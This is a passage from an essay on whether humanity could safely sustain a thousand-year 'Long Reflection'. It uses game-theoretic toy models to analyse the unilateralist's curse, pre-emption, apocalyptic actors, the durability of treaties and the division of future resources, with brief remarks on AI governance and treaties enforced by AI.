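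Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that they give few details about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. For example, they hope for a more united humanity, but at least two countries already contain over 15 per cent of the world's people, and many have at least 5 per cent. A united humanity would have at most about twenty times as many people to protect as one of these countries, so he thinks its concern about extinction would grow by no more than a factor of twenty. Greater patience would be hard to achieve, because voters might reject a government that cared much more about the distant future than they did.

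Thorstad considers an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner one of the best for the hypothesis. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should shift resources into safety. If they do this well enough and safety spending is effective enough, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero.

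Thorstad has two main objections to the model. First, the most worrying risks come more from new technology than from consumption, and safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also direct one towards it. Second, the model assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, but each country would rather let others pay to protect the world.

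Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) also rejects the idea that settling other planets would soon bring safety. Settlements would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these are a tiny part of the risk on Ord's figures. Settlements would protect much less against a hostile superintelligence or an engineered plague that travellers could carry between planets. Very distant settlements might be safer, but would take many millennia to build. A Long Reflection can't rely on such settlements anyway, since it would postpone them.

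These doubts count less against a thousand-year reflection than against the claim Thorstad is criticising, that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value. That claim requires humanity to survive for an enormously long time afterwards, so he regards even a later risk of 1 per cent a century as too high for it. Over ten centuries, however, 1 per cent a century is almost exactly what a 10 per cent budget allows. Someone could agree with Thorstad that permanent safety is unlikely and still think that humanity might manage one fairly safe millennium.

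Jebari and Adler, in a paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden, defend the hypothesis on different grounds. They expect a world system of governance to emerge, probably within a few centuries. Its global institutions would settle disputes, build trust and reduce military competition between great powers, and it could be anything from a union of sovereign states to a world state. They argue that Thorstad considers only how much a government cares about extinction, and that the greater benefit would come from ending the rivalry that makes governments build dangerous weapons quickly and carelessly. They cite the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox and which accidentally released anthrax in 1979.

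This is a good reply to Thorstad's factor of twenty, since a government without a rival may take fewer risks even if it cares no more about extinction than before. It also fits the timescale, because Jebari and Adler claim only that the following centuries and perhaps millennia are likely to be survivable. But they admit that it is difficult to predict how much the risk would fall. They give a reason to expect less risk, but they don't show that it would fall 17-fold or that the system would last a thousand years.

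Much depends on where the danger comes from. In one picture Sittler describes, a few causes, such as great-power war and pandemics, account for most of the risk. Humanity could then deal with them one by one, and long survival would be good evidence that it had succeeded. In the other, which he takes from Bostrom, inventors keep drawing balls from an urn of possible technologies, and any new ball might be the black one that destroys civilisation. Success with earlier inventions then gives little protection against the next. If each dangerous technology carries an independent 1 per cent risk, a 10 per cent limit on total risk over a thousand years allows only ten of them.

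A world system of governance would help most if the risk came from only a few causes, because nearly all of Jebari and Adler's mechanisms act on governments. They consider terrorist attacks and small conflicts unlikely to threaten extinction, since only great powers could use enough weapons at once. That may be true of nuclear war, but not of an engineered pathogen or a self-replicating probe that a small group could build. Peace between the great powers would do little to stop such a group.

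## Why many independent actors raise the risk

The limit on yearly risk covers everyone who could end the reflection, so the more of them there are, the safer each one has to be. Suppose that 200 actors, about as many as there are states, could each launch a probe or release a deadly pathogen. Keeping the total risk over a thousand years to 1 per cent means keeping their combined yearly risk to 1 in 100,000. If that risk were divided equally, each actor's limit would be 1 in 20 million a year. If cheaper technology raised the number of actors to a million, each one's limit would fall to 1 in 100 billion.

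The shares needn't be equal, but careful actors can't make up for a reckless one. A single actor with a 1 per cent chance of ending the reflection in a given year would use a thousand times the whole yearly allowance, even if the other 199 posed no risk. That actor might be mistaken, greedy, frightened or malicious, and safeguards against mistakes may do nothing to prevent malice.

### Honest mistakes

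A group of well-meaning actors will take a harmful step too often if any one of them can take it alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good. The twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the world cools by almost a degree.

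In 1859, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, which had almost none. Thomas Austin, a rich landowner, thought a few rabbits would do little harm and provide some hunting, so he imported a dozen or two. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

In the model, each of N actors estimates the value of an act and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The true value is negative, but each estimate contains a random error. If p is the probability that one actor's error makes the act look good, the probability that at least one of them acts is:

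1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 100 independent actors has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging the act, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. This chance can be high even for a small group. If the act's true value is −1 and the actors' errors have a standard deviation of 1, each actor has about a 16 per cent chance of misjudging it, and with four actors the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent. As the number of actors grows, the probability approaches certainty, unless the act is so bad that no possible error could make it look good.

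In the model, nobody is selfish, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high even though the average of many estimates tends to be accurate. Adding more actors tends to push the highest estimate up further.

The formula covers a single decision, but over a thousand years each actor would have many chances to reconsider. New leaders might judge the same act differently. If 200 states each reconsidered the question every 20 years, they would make 10,000 decisions over the millennium. To keep the total risk within 1 per cent, each decision could have only about a one in a million chance of being a fatal mistake.

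### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which actors who care about the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the bias. The obvious way is to talk first, since people who pool their evidence may come to agree. But they may not know who else could act, and the evidence may itself be dangerous to share, as when scientists consider publishing a way to make a deadly virus. People also often disagree after hearing the same facts.

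Actors who can't confer can still allow for the curse. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than she thinks the item is worth, because if she wins, everyone else probably valued it less. Someone about to launch a probe could likewise ask why nobody else has launched one. In one version of the model, where true values average zero and vary as much as the errors in estimating them, a lone actor should go ahead on any positive estimate. With two actors, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people could manage such calculations.

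*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out how far this kind of reasoning could help. Suppose 15 scientists must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. Each has evidence that is right 75 per cent of the time, and each considers publishing a harmful paper as bad as failing to publish a useful one. If the paper is harmful and they all follow their own evidence, the chance that at least one will publish it is almost 99 per cent.

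A rational scientist notices that her choice matters only if the other 14 stay silent, which suggests that they have seen unfavourable evidence. But if everyone stayed silent for this reason, she could learn nothing from their silence and might as well trust her own evidence. In equilibrium, each scientist with favourable evidence publishes about 15 per cent of the time. By the post's formula, the chance that someone publishes a harmful paper is then about 43 per cent. With a majority vote, it would be under 2 per cent.

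The 43 per cent chance of disaster, which would be hopeless for a reflection, assumes that an irreversible mistake is only as bad as a missed opportunity. Someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad should act only if at least 99 per cent sure that acting is right. If nobody's evidence is more than 75 per cent reliable, rational actors with that standard never act, however many there are. So the curse would be much weaker among people who accepted the case for waiting, but it would remain strong among those who saw little harm in acting early, and any one of them could end the reflection.

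Actors can also defer to the group while privately disagreeing with it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the bias, although a majority vote gives better results because it follows the middle estimate. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. This shows that scientists can restrain themselves when the risk is serious, but they only needed to do so for less than a year.

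A vote, like Ord's supermajority rule, doesn't stop an actor who ignores it. Bostrom and colleagues note that national laws don't solve this, because the most permissive country can still decide for everyone.

Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that existing institutions contain the curse in most areas of life. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug can pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials will probably catch any danger. He also thinks it very unlikely that a single city would start altering the climate over the objections of the rest of the world. But he makes exceptions for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where institutions have had little chance to learn from experience. Most acts that could end a reflection fall under these exceptions. Nobody has launched a self-replicating probe,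 for instance, and the reflection's guardians could not learn from an error that ended it.

### When actors share the same errors

The formula assumes the actors make mistakes independently. In practice they would read much of the same research and might all rely on the same faulty theory, so they would tend to be right or wrong together. Li and Hai (2026) model this for groups of AI systems in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, but the mathematics applies equally to people. As the correlation between errors approaches 1, the group behaves increasingly like one actor. For 100 actors who each have a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one acts falls from 63 per cent with independent errors towards 1 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, their model gives about 23 per cent.

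Correlation therefore weakens the curse but also makes voting a less reliable remedy. Suppose each voter is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority in a large enough electorate is almost never wrong. With a correlation of 0.5, even an infinitely large electorate would choose the wrong answer about 12 per cent of the time. If humanity came to share a mistaken idea, it could vote overwhelmingly to end the reflection, and no rule against unilateral action would prevent this.

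### Whether unilateral action is usually good

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, lists several mavericks whom many people now admire. Ignaz Semmelweis urged his fellow doctors to wash their hands, Harriet Tubman helped slaves escape, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. On this view, a general rule of conformity would slow progress in most fields and do little good in the few where caution matters.

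Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have done more harm than good if people had always followed it. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that it seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They suggest that people may remember successful acts of defiance better than failed ones. Past societies may also have been far too deferential, so that the curse partly corrected an opposite bias. Or humanity may have been lucky, since many separate acts of defiance could amount to one large bet on science, which could pay off even if it was unwise.

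The objection is convincing for most of life, where people can abandon an idea that turns out badly, as doctors could have stopped washing their hands if the practice had turned out badly. It is much weaker for irreversible acts, where a long run of successes doesn't compensate for one failure. A commenter on the post makes a similar point about modern technology. Petrov's case even favours restraint, since he used his independent judgement to avoid starting something nobody could have undone.

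If the reflection went wrong, for example because its guardians became tyrants, someone who broke their rules might do a great deal of good, and a system that made defiance impossible would protect the tyranny too. The curse also works in reverse when any one member can block a decision, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. If everyone had a veto over ending the reflection, the most pessimistic actor could keep it going indefinitely.

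### The prize for going first

Some actors would understand the danger to everyone else and go ahead anyway. Stocker fears this because the first group to explore the galaxy might gain more than it would lose by not waiting. He compares this to the Allies' decision to develop nuclear weapons in order to deny them to the Axis powers. The more likely it is that somebody will break the reflection, the less anyone can expect to gain by waiting, which makes a break more likely still. Stocker concludes that if everybody knew this, they would also know that the reflection had no chance of being completed.

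Whether many independent actors raise the risk depends on the size of the reward. In a simple game, five equal powers each choose whether to wait or break the reflection. If all five wait, each gets 0.3 units of whatever it values. A power that breaks first gets 0.25 whatever the others do. A power that waits while another breaks gets nothing.

Let x be the probability that all four others wait. Waiting is worth 0.3x on average and breaking is worth 0.25, so waiting is better if x is above 0.25/0.3, or about 83 per cent. If the others decide independently, each must be about 95.5 per cent likely to wait, since 0.955^4 is about 0.83. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the others will too.

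The collapse Stocker predicts is possible but not certain, because there are two equilibria, even when everyone knows the payoffs. All the powers will break if each expects the others to, but if each expects the others to wait, they will all wait, and none could do better by breaking. Stocker's spiral begins only if confidence falls below the threshold. Above it, every sign that one power will wait gives the others more reason to wait.

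Stocker would be right if breaking were worth more than 0.3, because an actor would then do better by breaking even if everyone else was sure to wait. Cooperation would also be harder with more actors. With 200 actors and the original payoffs, each would have to be about 99.9 per cent likely to wait. If breaking were worth only 0.1, cooperation among five powers would be easier, since each would need to be only about 76 per cent likely to wait.

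A bigger difficulty is that the full reward for waiting comes after a thousand years. If the powers discount future benefits by just 0.02 per cent a year, the 0.3 is worth less than 0.25 at the start, so breaking is better even if they trust each other completely. Few governments are nearly that patient. But an impatient government would also care little about distant galaxies, which would take far longer than a thousand years to reach. It would be more tempted by quick rewards, such as military dominance on Earth.

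Stocker asks why 500 generations would sacrifice their own interests during a 10,000-year reflection for people so far in the future. Even a thousand-year reflection would require this sacrifice from about 50 generations. He suggests that people might accept it if they could live to see the end, though this would again mean extending human life before the reflection had considered whether to do so.

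The level of trust that makes waiting rational is also far too low to make the reflection safe. If each of the five powers had a 95.5 per cent chance of waiting in a given year, the chance that at least one would not wait would be about 20 per cent, roughly 2,000 times the yearly risk that a 10 per cent budget over a thousand years allows. To stay within the budget, each power would need to be almost certain to wait every year, and changes of government or technology could alter what the powers expect of one another at any time.

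### Breaking first out of fear

A power might also lock in its own best guess about what is valuable because it fears a rival is about to impose something worse, such as a permanent dictatorship. Aird hoped to avoid such pre-emption, which can tempt even a power that would much prefer to wait.

In the game, fear of a rival's victory lowers the value of waiting while another power breaks. Suppose it falls from 0 to −1. Waiting is then worth 0.3x − (1 − x), where x is the chance that all rivals wait. This is more than 0.25 only if x is above about 96 per cent, so each rival would have to be about 99 per cent likely to wait. Unselfish powers may be especially prone to this fear, because they care about what a rival's victory would mean for everyone.

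The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a choice of this kind in 1939, when he realised that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first kept the idea secret because he considered it a threat to mankind. After the war began, he told his colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and this started Britain's own project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

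The unilateralist's curse also applies to fears of this kind. Even if no power intends to break the reflection, the one that most overestimates the threat from its rivals may act first. Suppose each of five powers has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of wrongly concluding that it must pre-empt a rival. The reflection would then have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

Pre-emption could become more tempting as the Reflection neared its conclusion. A power that expected a payoff of only 0.1 from the final settlement, instead of 0.3, would do better to break the agreement, even if it trusted all the others. MacAskill's idea that different parts of civilisation might pursue different goals could help, because those who lost the argument would still be promised something. They would need a reason to believe that the winners would keep the promise, perhaps a treaty.

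### People who want to destroy

Trust and careful judgement would not stop somewho wanted civilisation to end. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. The term is part of his vulnerable world hypothesis, which Nielsen (2023) quotes and discusses in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

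This condition has three features. First, governments have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something illegal, even if more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes it. Second, countries have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where they see vital security interests at stake. Third, people have the usual wide range of motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

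Bostrom calls the simplest kind of vulnerability "easy nukes". *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a page on the EA Forum, quotes his definition of it as a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Real nuclear weapons are hard to build, and the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. But Nielsen calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so energy is not what makes the bombs so expensive. The world is safer because nobody knows an easy way to produce the nuclear material, and because governments control its distribution.

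As destructive technology gets cheaper, more actors could destroy civilisation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one person in 10 million would do so if they could. That makes 800 people in a world of 8 billion. They pose little risk while building the necessary weapon takes the resources of a superpower. If a million specialists could each build it, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one would want to use it. If 100 million people could build it, about ten would want to use it. To keep the yearly risk within 1 in 100,000, each of those ten could have no more than a one in a million chance of succeeding in any year.

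Publication can also raise the number of capable actors. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. Then, as Bostrom and colleagues recount, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of important decisions. Readers still lacked the materials to build a bomb. If a weapon needed only common materials, one such article could let almost anyone build it.

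Nielsen considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and describes a rough opposite, the friendly world hypothesis. In such a world, people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance remain as weak as they are now. He also warns against relying on intuition. Admiral William Leahy, for example, a senior American commander who knew a great deal about explosives, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off.

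The case against a Long Reflection doesn't require the vulnerable world hypothesis. Devastation could be far from inevitable and still be more than 10 per cent likely within a thousand years. A world that is friendly in Nielsen's sense could therefore still be too dangerous for a reflection of that length. A vulnerable world also wouldn't necessarily rule out a reflection, since the devastation might not be permanent.

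### What defensive technology could do

Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This could help even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because the order of the inventions matters. A good system for detecting new diseases, for example, would be much more useful if it were built before a terrorist could engineer a plague. Bostrom also favours better ways to discover secret weapons programmes, and warns against forms of geoengineering that would let one person alter the climate.

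Nielsen adds that whether a weapon is catastrophic depends partly on the world it is used in. A pathogen that could cause a pandemic in one population might do little harm in another that was already immune. Defence can therefore make up for a growing number of dangerous people by making each of them less likely to succeed. If a hundred times as many people became able to attack, defenders would have to make each attack a hundred times less likely to succeed to keep the total risk the same.

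Companies and their customers, like countries, would rather let others pay for safety, so the market won't supply enough of it. Nielsen suggests taxing technologies for the dangers they impose on others. Even generous safety funding might not be enough, because defenders can't prepare for a weapon nobody has imagined. Where no defence is possible, the only protection is to prevent the attack, which is why Bostrom also considers surveillance and world government.

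Defence could also help deter selfish and frightened powers. Suppose a shared fleet could stop half of all illegal launches, and a power whose launch failed got nothing. Breaking the reflection would then be worth only 0.125 on average. If one rival was sure to break, waiting would be worth 0.15, an even chance of stopping that rival and eventually receiving 0.3, so one defector would no longer give the other powers a selfish reason to follow. But if all four rivals were sure to break, waiting would be worth less than 0.02, so a general loss of trust could still end the reflection.

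## Whether agreements between many powers could last

Powers that couldn't rely on trust might try to bind one another by treaty. To protect a thousand-year reflection, the treaty would have to cover everyone able to end the reflection, including states, companies and small groups. Inspectors would have to detect preparations for any act that could end it, such as launching a space probe, because detecting the probe after launch wouldn't bring it back. Members would have to deter or stop such acts. The treaty would also have to outlive every government that signed it and keep up with technologies nobody had foreseen at the start.

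A treaty that did all this fairly well could still fail. Suppose it covers everyone, inspectors notice 99 per cent of attempts in preparation, and a shared force stops 99 per cent of those. About 2 per cent of attempts would still succeed. With one serious attempt every ten years, the reflection would have about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. To keep the total risk over that period within 10 per cent, the treaty could let through only about one attempt in 950.

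### What existing agreements have achieved

*Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) suggests that people who want to design a reflection should study how earlier treaties came about, including those on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

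India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and it lets five members keep their weapons. Detection has also been patchy. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors learned its size only after the Gulf War of 1991. In North Korea, inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium in 1992, but nobody stopped the programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty lets any member leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

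The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no verification regime, so its members have largely had to trust one another to comply. The Soviet Union joined at the start and secretly expanded its own programme. Western governments suspected this but learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Diplomats later spent six years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations while exposing military and commercial secrets.

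The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, comes closest to meeting all four demands. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it. Members restrict trade in the chemicals with outsiders, and rich countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones convert their factories. Production and use have fallen by about 99 per cent. The members have also updated the treaty as industry switched to new chemicals. In 2016 they added a group of substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate.

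Even so, somebody broke the ban on CFC-11. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of the chemical had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions had fallen again by 2019. That was soon enough for the ozone layer, which can recover from a few years of extra pollution, but guardians who took six years to notice a self-replicating probe would be too late.

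The norm against heritable genome editing shows how easily one person can break a rule that almost every government supports. A 2020 survey of national policies by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos and none explicitly allowed them. But in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had already announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none had raised a public alarm. By the time a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, a third edited child had been born.

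A change of government can undo an agreement even if no party is secretly cheating. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Three years later a new American president withdrew the United States from the deal, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. A thousand-year treaty would have to survive hundreds of elections in every major democracy, as well as coups and successions elsewhere.

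The successes were easier to achieve because nuclear weapons are expensive and need rare materials, and companies could replace most ozone-destroying chemicals at a tolerable cost. One commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* thinks people could delay a technology if it was very expensive and brought no clear private benefit, but doubts that anyone could forbid treatments that let people live past 120. By that test, an expensive early space probe would be easier to control than a cheap pathogen, and both would be easier to control than medicine that millions of people wanted for themselves.

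Governments are still far from meeting the four demands for artificial intelligence, the current test case. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want countries to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. They say this would require monitoring of specialised chips and agreement among rival states, and they list about 400 open research questions on this and other AI strategies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue"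 with China (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Auditors may catch some problems at the six companies, and talks may lead to a treaty, but neither arrangement gives anyone the power to force a developer to stop.

### How long political orders have lasted

All these agreements are less than 60 years old. Records of other institutions go back further, and few of those institutions have lasted close to a thousand years.

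National constitutions, like long-term treaties, are meant to bind people who are not yet born. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) applied survival analysis to more than 900 constitutions adopted since 1789 and estimated a life expectancy of about 19 years. Constitutions tended to last longer if many groups had helped write them, if they were detailed and if they were fairly easy to amend.

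The finding about amendments is awkward for Ord, who took constitutions as his model for a commitment that later generations could overturn only with great difficulty. People are more likely to abandon an agreement entirely if they can't adjust it, but if adjusting it is easy, they may one day vote to permit the act its founders most wanted to prevent.

International organisations have lasted better than constitutions, but many have still ended. In *Death of international organizations* (2020), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied about 560 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 and found that more than a third no longer existed. Others still have an office and a budget but do little work.

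For longer periods, the best evidence comes from empires and states. In *The Life-Spans of Empires*, Samuel Arbesman (2011) examined 41 ancient empires using dates compiled by the political scientist Rein Taagepera. The empires lasted about 220 years on average, and an old empire was no more or less likely to collapse in a given year than a young one. At that rate, an empire would have about a 1 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

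In *The vulnerability of aging states*, a survival analysis of 324 premodern states, Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) found that the yearly risk of collapse rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. The two studies' results differ for young states, but neither study found that states become safer with age. The founders of a reflection therefore couldn't assume that it would be secure once it had survived its early years.

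These figures exaggerate the problem in one way, because an agreement can outlive the governments that made it. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia took over its treaty obligations. A thousand-year order might pass through several regimes in the same way. If each lasted 220 years on average, there would be four or five handovers. Under a 10 per cent risk budget, each handover could have only about a 2 per cent chance of ending the reflection, even if nothing else threatened it.

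The handovers would also have to leave no gap. Priests at the Ise Shrine in Japan have rebuilt its main hall about every 20 years since 690, but war and poverty once interrupted the custom for more than a century. The tradition survived because the priests could start again, whereas a ban on launching probes has to hold every year.

### Treaties that machines enforce

The past may also be a poor guide to how long future institutions could last. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. Past rulers lost control partly because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values and couldn't build institutions that would faithfully carry out their wishes. New technologies also kept upsetting their plans. MacAskill thinks these causes of change may disappear, especially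 if people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can.

Two countries could then write a treaty and train an AGI whose goal was to enforce it. They would store copies in many places so nobody could destroy them all. Whenever they suspected the system had drifted from the treaty's purpose, they could reload the original and ask it to check. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Each country would also need proof that every military and police AI on both sides was loyal to the treaty. That would require people to understand the inner workings of such systems much better than they do now.

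A treaty of this kind could meet the fourth demand in a way no treaty has before. It might also meet the second and third, if the machines could watch for violations and stop them. MacAskill thinks many countries would want such treaties, though not necessarily permanent ones, to avoid the losses of war. But the machines would enforce bad clauses as reliably as good ones. A treaty with no way to amend it would lock in part of the future before the reflection began. If it could be amended, its safety would depend on the people able to amend it. An agreement that controlled every army might also amount to a singleton, even if its members still called themselves independent.

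### Whether cooperation will keep growing

Supporters of the Long Reflection can point out that human cooperation has grown in scale. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in 1978 that the world had about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, most of them villages or small bands. Today it has about 200 states, and some of them keep the peace among hundreds of millions of people. France and Germany, which fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, now share a currency and an open border.

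The trend is real, but voluntary agreement doesn't explain most of it. Carneiro explained it by competition, in which stronger societies conquered or absorbed weaker ones. If that process continued, it would lead to a single power rather than a durable treaty among many. The number of states has also sometimes risen. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because colonial empires broke up. The European example is more encouraging because the members joined by choice, although Britain's departure in 2020 showed that they can also leave.

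### What abundance would change

If technology made everyone far richer, the powers might have less reason to fight over shares. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked his audience to imagine that humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. A 2024 essay with the same title develops the argument in more detail.

Suppose two powers each own half of everything, and new technology will multiply the total by 1,000. An equal split would make each power 1,000 times richer, while seizing 90 per cent would make one of them 1,800 times richer. If every doubling of wealth is worth the same, which economists call logarithmic utility, an equal split is worth about 6.9 units to each power and a 90 per cent share about 7.5. If failure would leave a power with only its original wealth, it would need a better than 92 per cent chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile.

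The result depends on how much a power would lose if its attempt failed. If it still received 10 per cent of the enlarged total, it would need only about a 73 per cent chance of success. The figure would be the same without any growth. Abundance therefore gives powers a good reason not to start a fight that would destroy the new wealth, but much less reason to avoid one that would only redistribute it.

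The 2024 essay also assumes that decision-makers compare the outcomes with their present wealth and choose only once. Someone who earns $100,000 a year might care much more about a second $100,000 than about receiving $200 million instead of $100 million. But over a thousand years the powers would face the choice repeatedly, and after the first few decades they would already be rich. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that rich people may have satisfied all their easily satisfied desires and have only desires for which more is always better. A power that valued its thousandth galaxy as much as its first would try to seize 90 per cent if its chance of success were above 56 per cent.

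Some people also want power over others, which technology can't make abundant for everyone. The 2024 essay accepts this and adds that security needs separate treatment. It suggests that defences could become so strong that one country's wealth wouldn't threaten another, but doesn't show how.

Abundance might help more by making the wait itself worthwhile. Stocker quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who called an infinitely remote goal a deception and said that a labourer needs at least a wage, or some pleasure in the work. A well-designed agreement could give each power a share of the new wealth every year that it complied. An impatient government would then lose something immediately by breaking the agreement, much as a poorer member of the Montreal Protocol could lose help with its factories.

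### Dividing the universe in advance

The powers might also be more willing to wait if they knew they would get something however the inquiry ended. In his interview with Perry, MacAskill considered dividing the universe into ten billion equal shares, one for each person alive. He put the number of galaxies at ten trillion, so each person would get about a thousand, which they could then trade. Someone who cared only about a beautiful Earth might give up distant galaxies for a promise that nobody would build on the Moon.

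Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values may expect more from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight. How much they gain depends on what they want. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie can gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob, even though she seems more like Bob, because no ceremony can honour both gods.

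Parties who feared they would never agree could adopt such a division as a fallback. They would settle in advance when the reflection must end and what would happen if they had reached no consensus by then. They might fix a date, or stop once new arguments had mostly stopped changing people's minds. A firm end would partly answer Hanson's fear that a minority could keep the reflection going forever.

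Fixed shares would probably be a safer fallback than a vote. Suppose five equal powers agree that, if they can't reach a consensus, any three may take everything and split it equally. If every coalition is equally likely, each power has a 60 per cent chance of getting a third, for an average of a fifth. An equal division would give each power a fifth for certain. A cautious power would prefer the certain share, and a power that expected to lose the vote would have a strong reason to break the reflection before the vote took place.

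The timing of the settlement would also matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who are still fairly poor might accept a bargain that covers their most pressing wants, but would be much harder to satisfy once they were rich. This favours settling early. But an early settlement would be based on the balance of power at that moment, and a country that grew much stronger over the next 500 years might refuse to honour it. People born later might also refuse if their ancestors had traded away their galaxies.

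Dividing the galaxies among many shareholders also carries a moral risk. MacAskill said that if there is a correct view of what is valuable, many shareholders might miss it. They could then use their thousand galaxies badly, even if the reflection had found the right answer. He hoped that well-informed people with enough time would agree, in which case it would hardly matter how the galaxies were divided.

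Owners could also use their shares to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless Bob hands over part of his share. Even if she never carries out the threat, Bob may lose most of what the settlement gave him. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would be stable.

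Finally, the parties would need to believe the promise. Aldred looked for research on how the first country to develop superintelligence could prove to others that it would share power afterwards, and found none on that exact question. He suggests that AI systems might make more credible promises than governments can, because a developer could build a commitment into a system and let others inspect it. MacAskill left open whether anyone could enforce a division. When Perry asked him how likely his plan was to happen, he declined to give a number but thought it "very unlikely".

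### What reaching the reflection would prove

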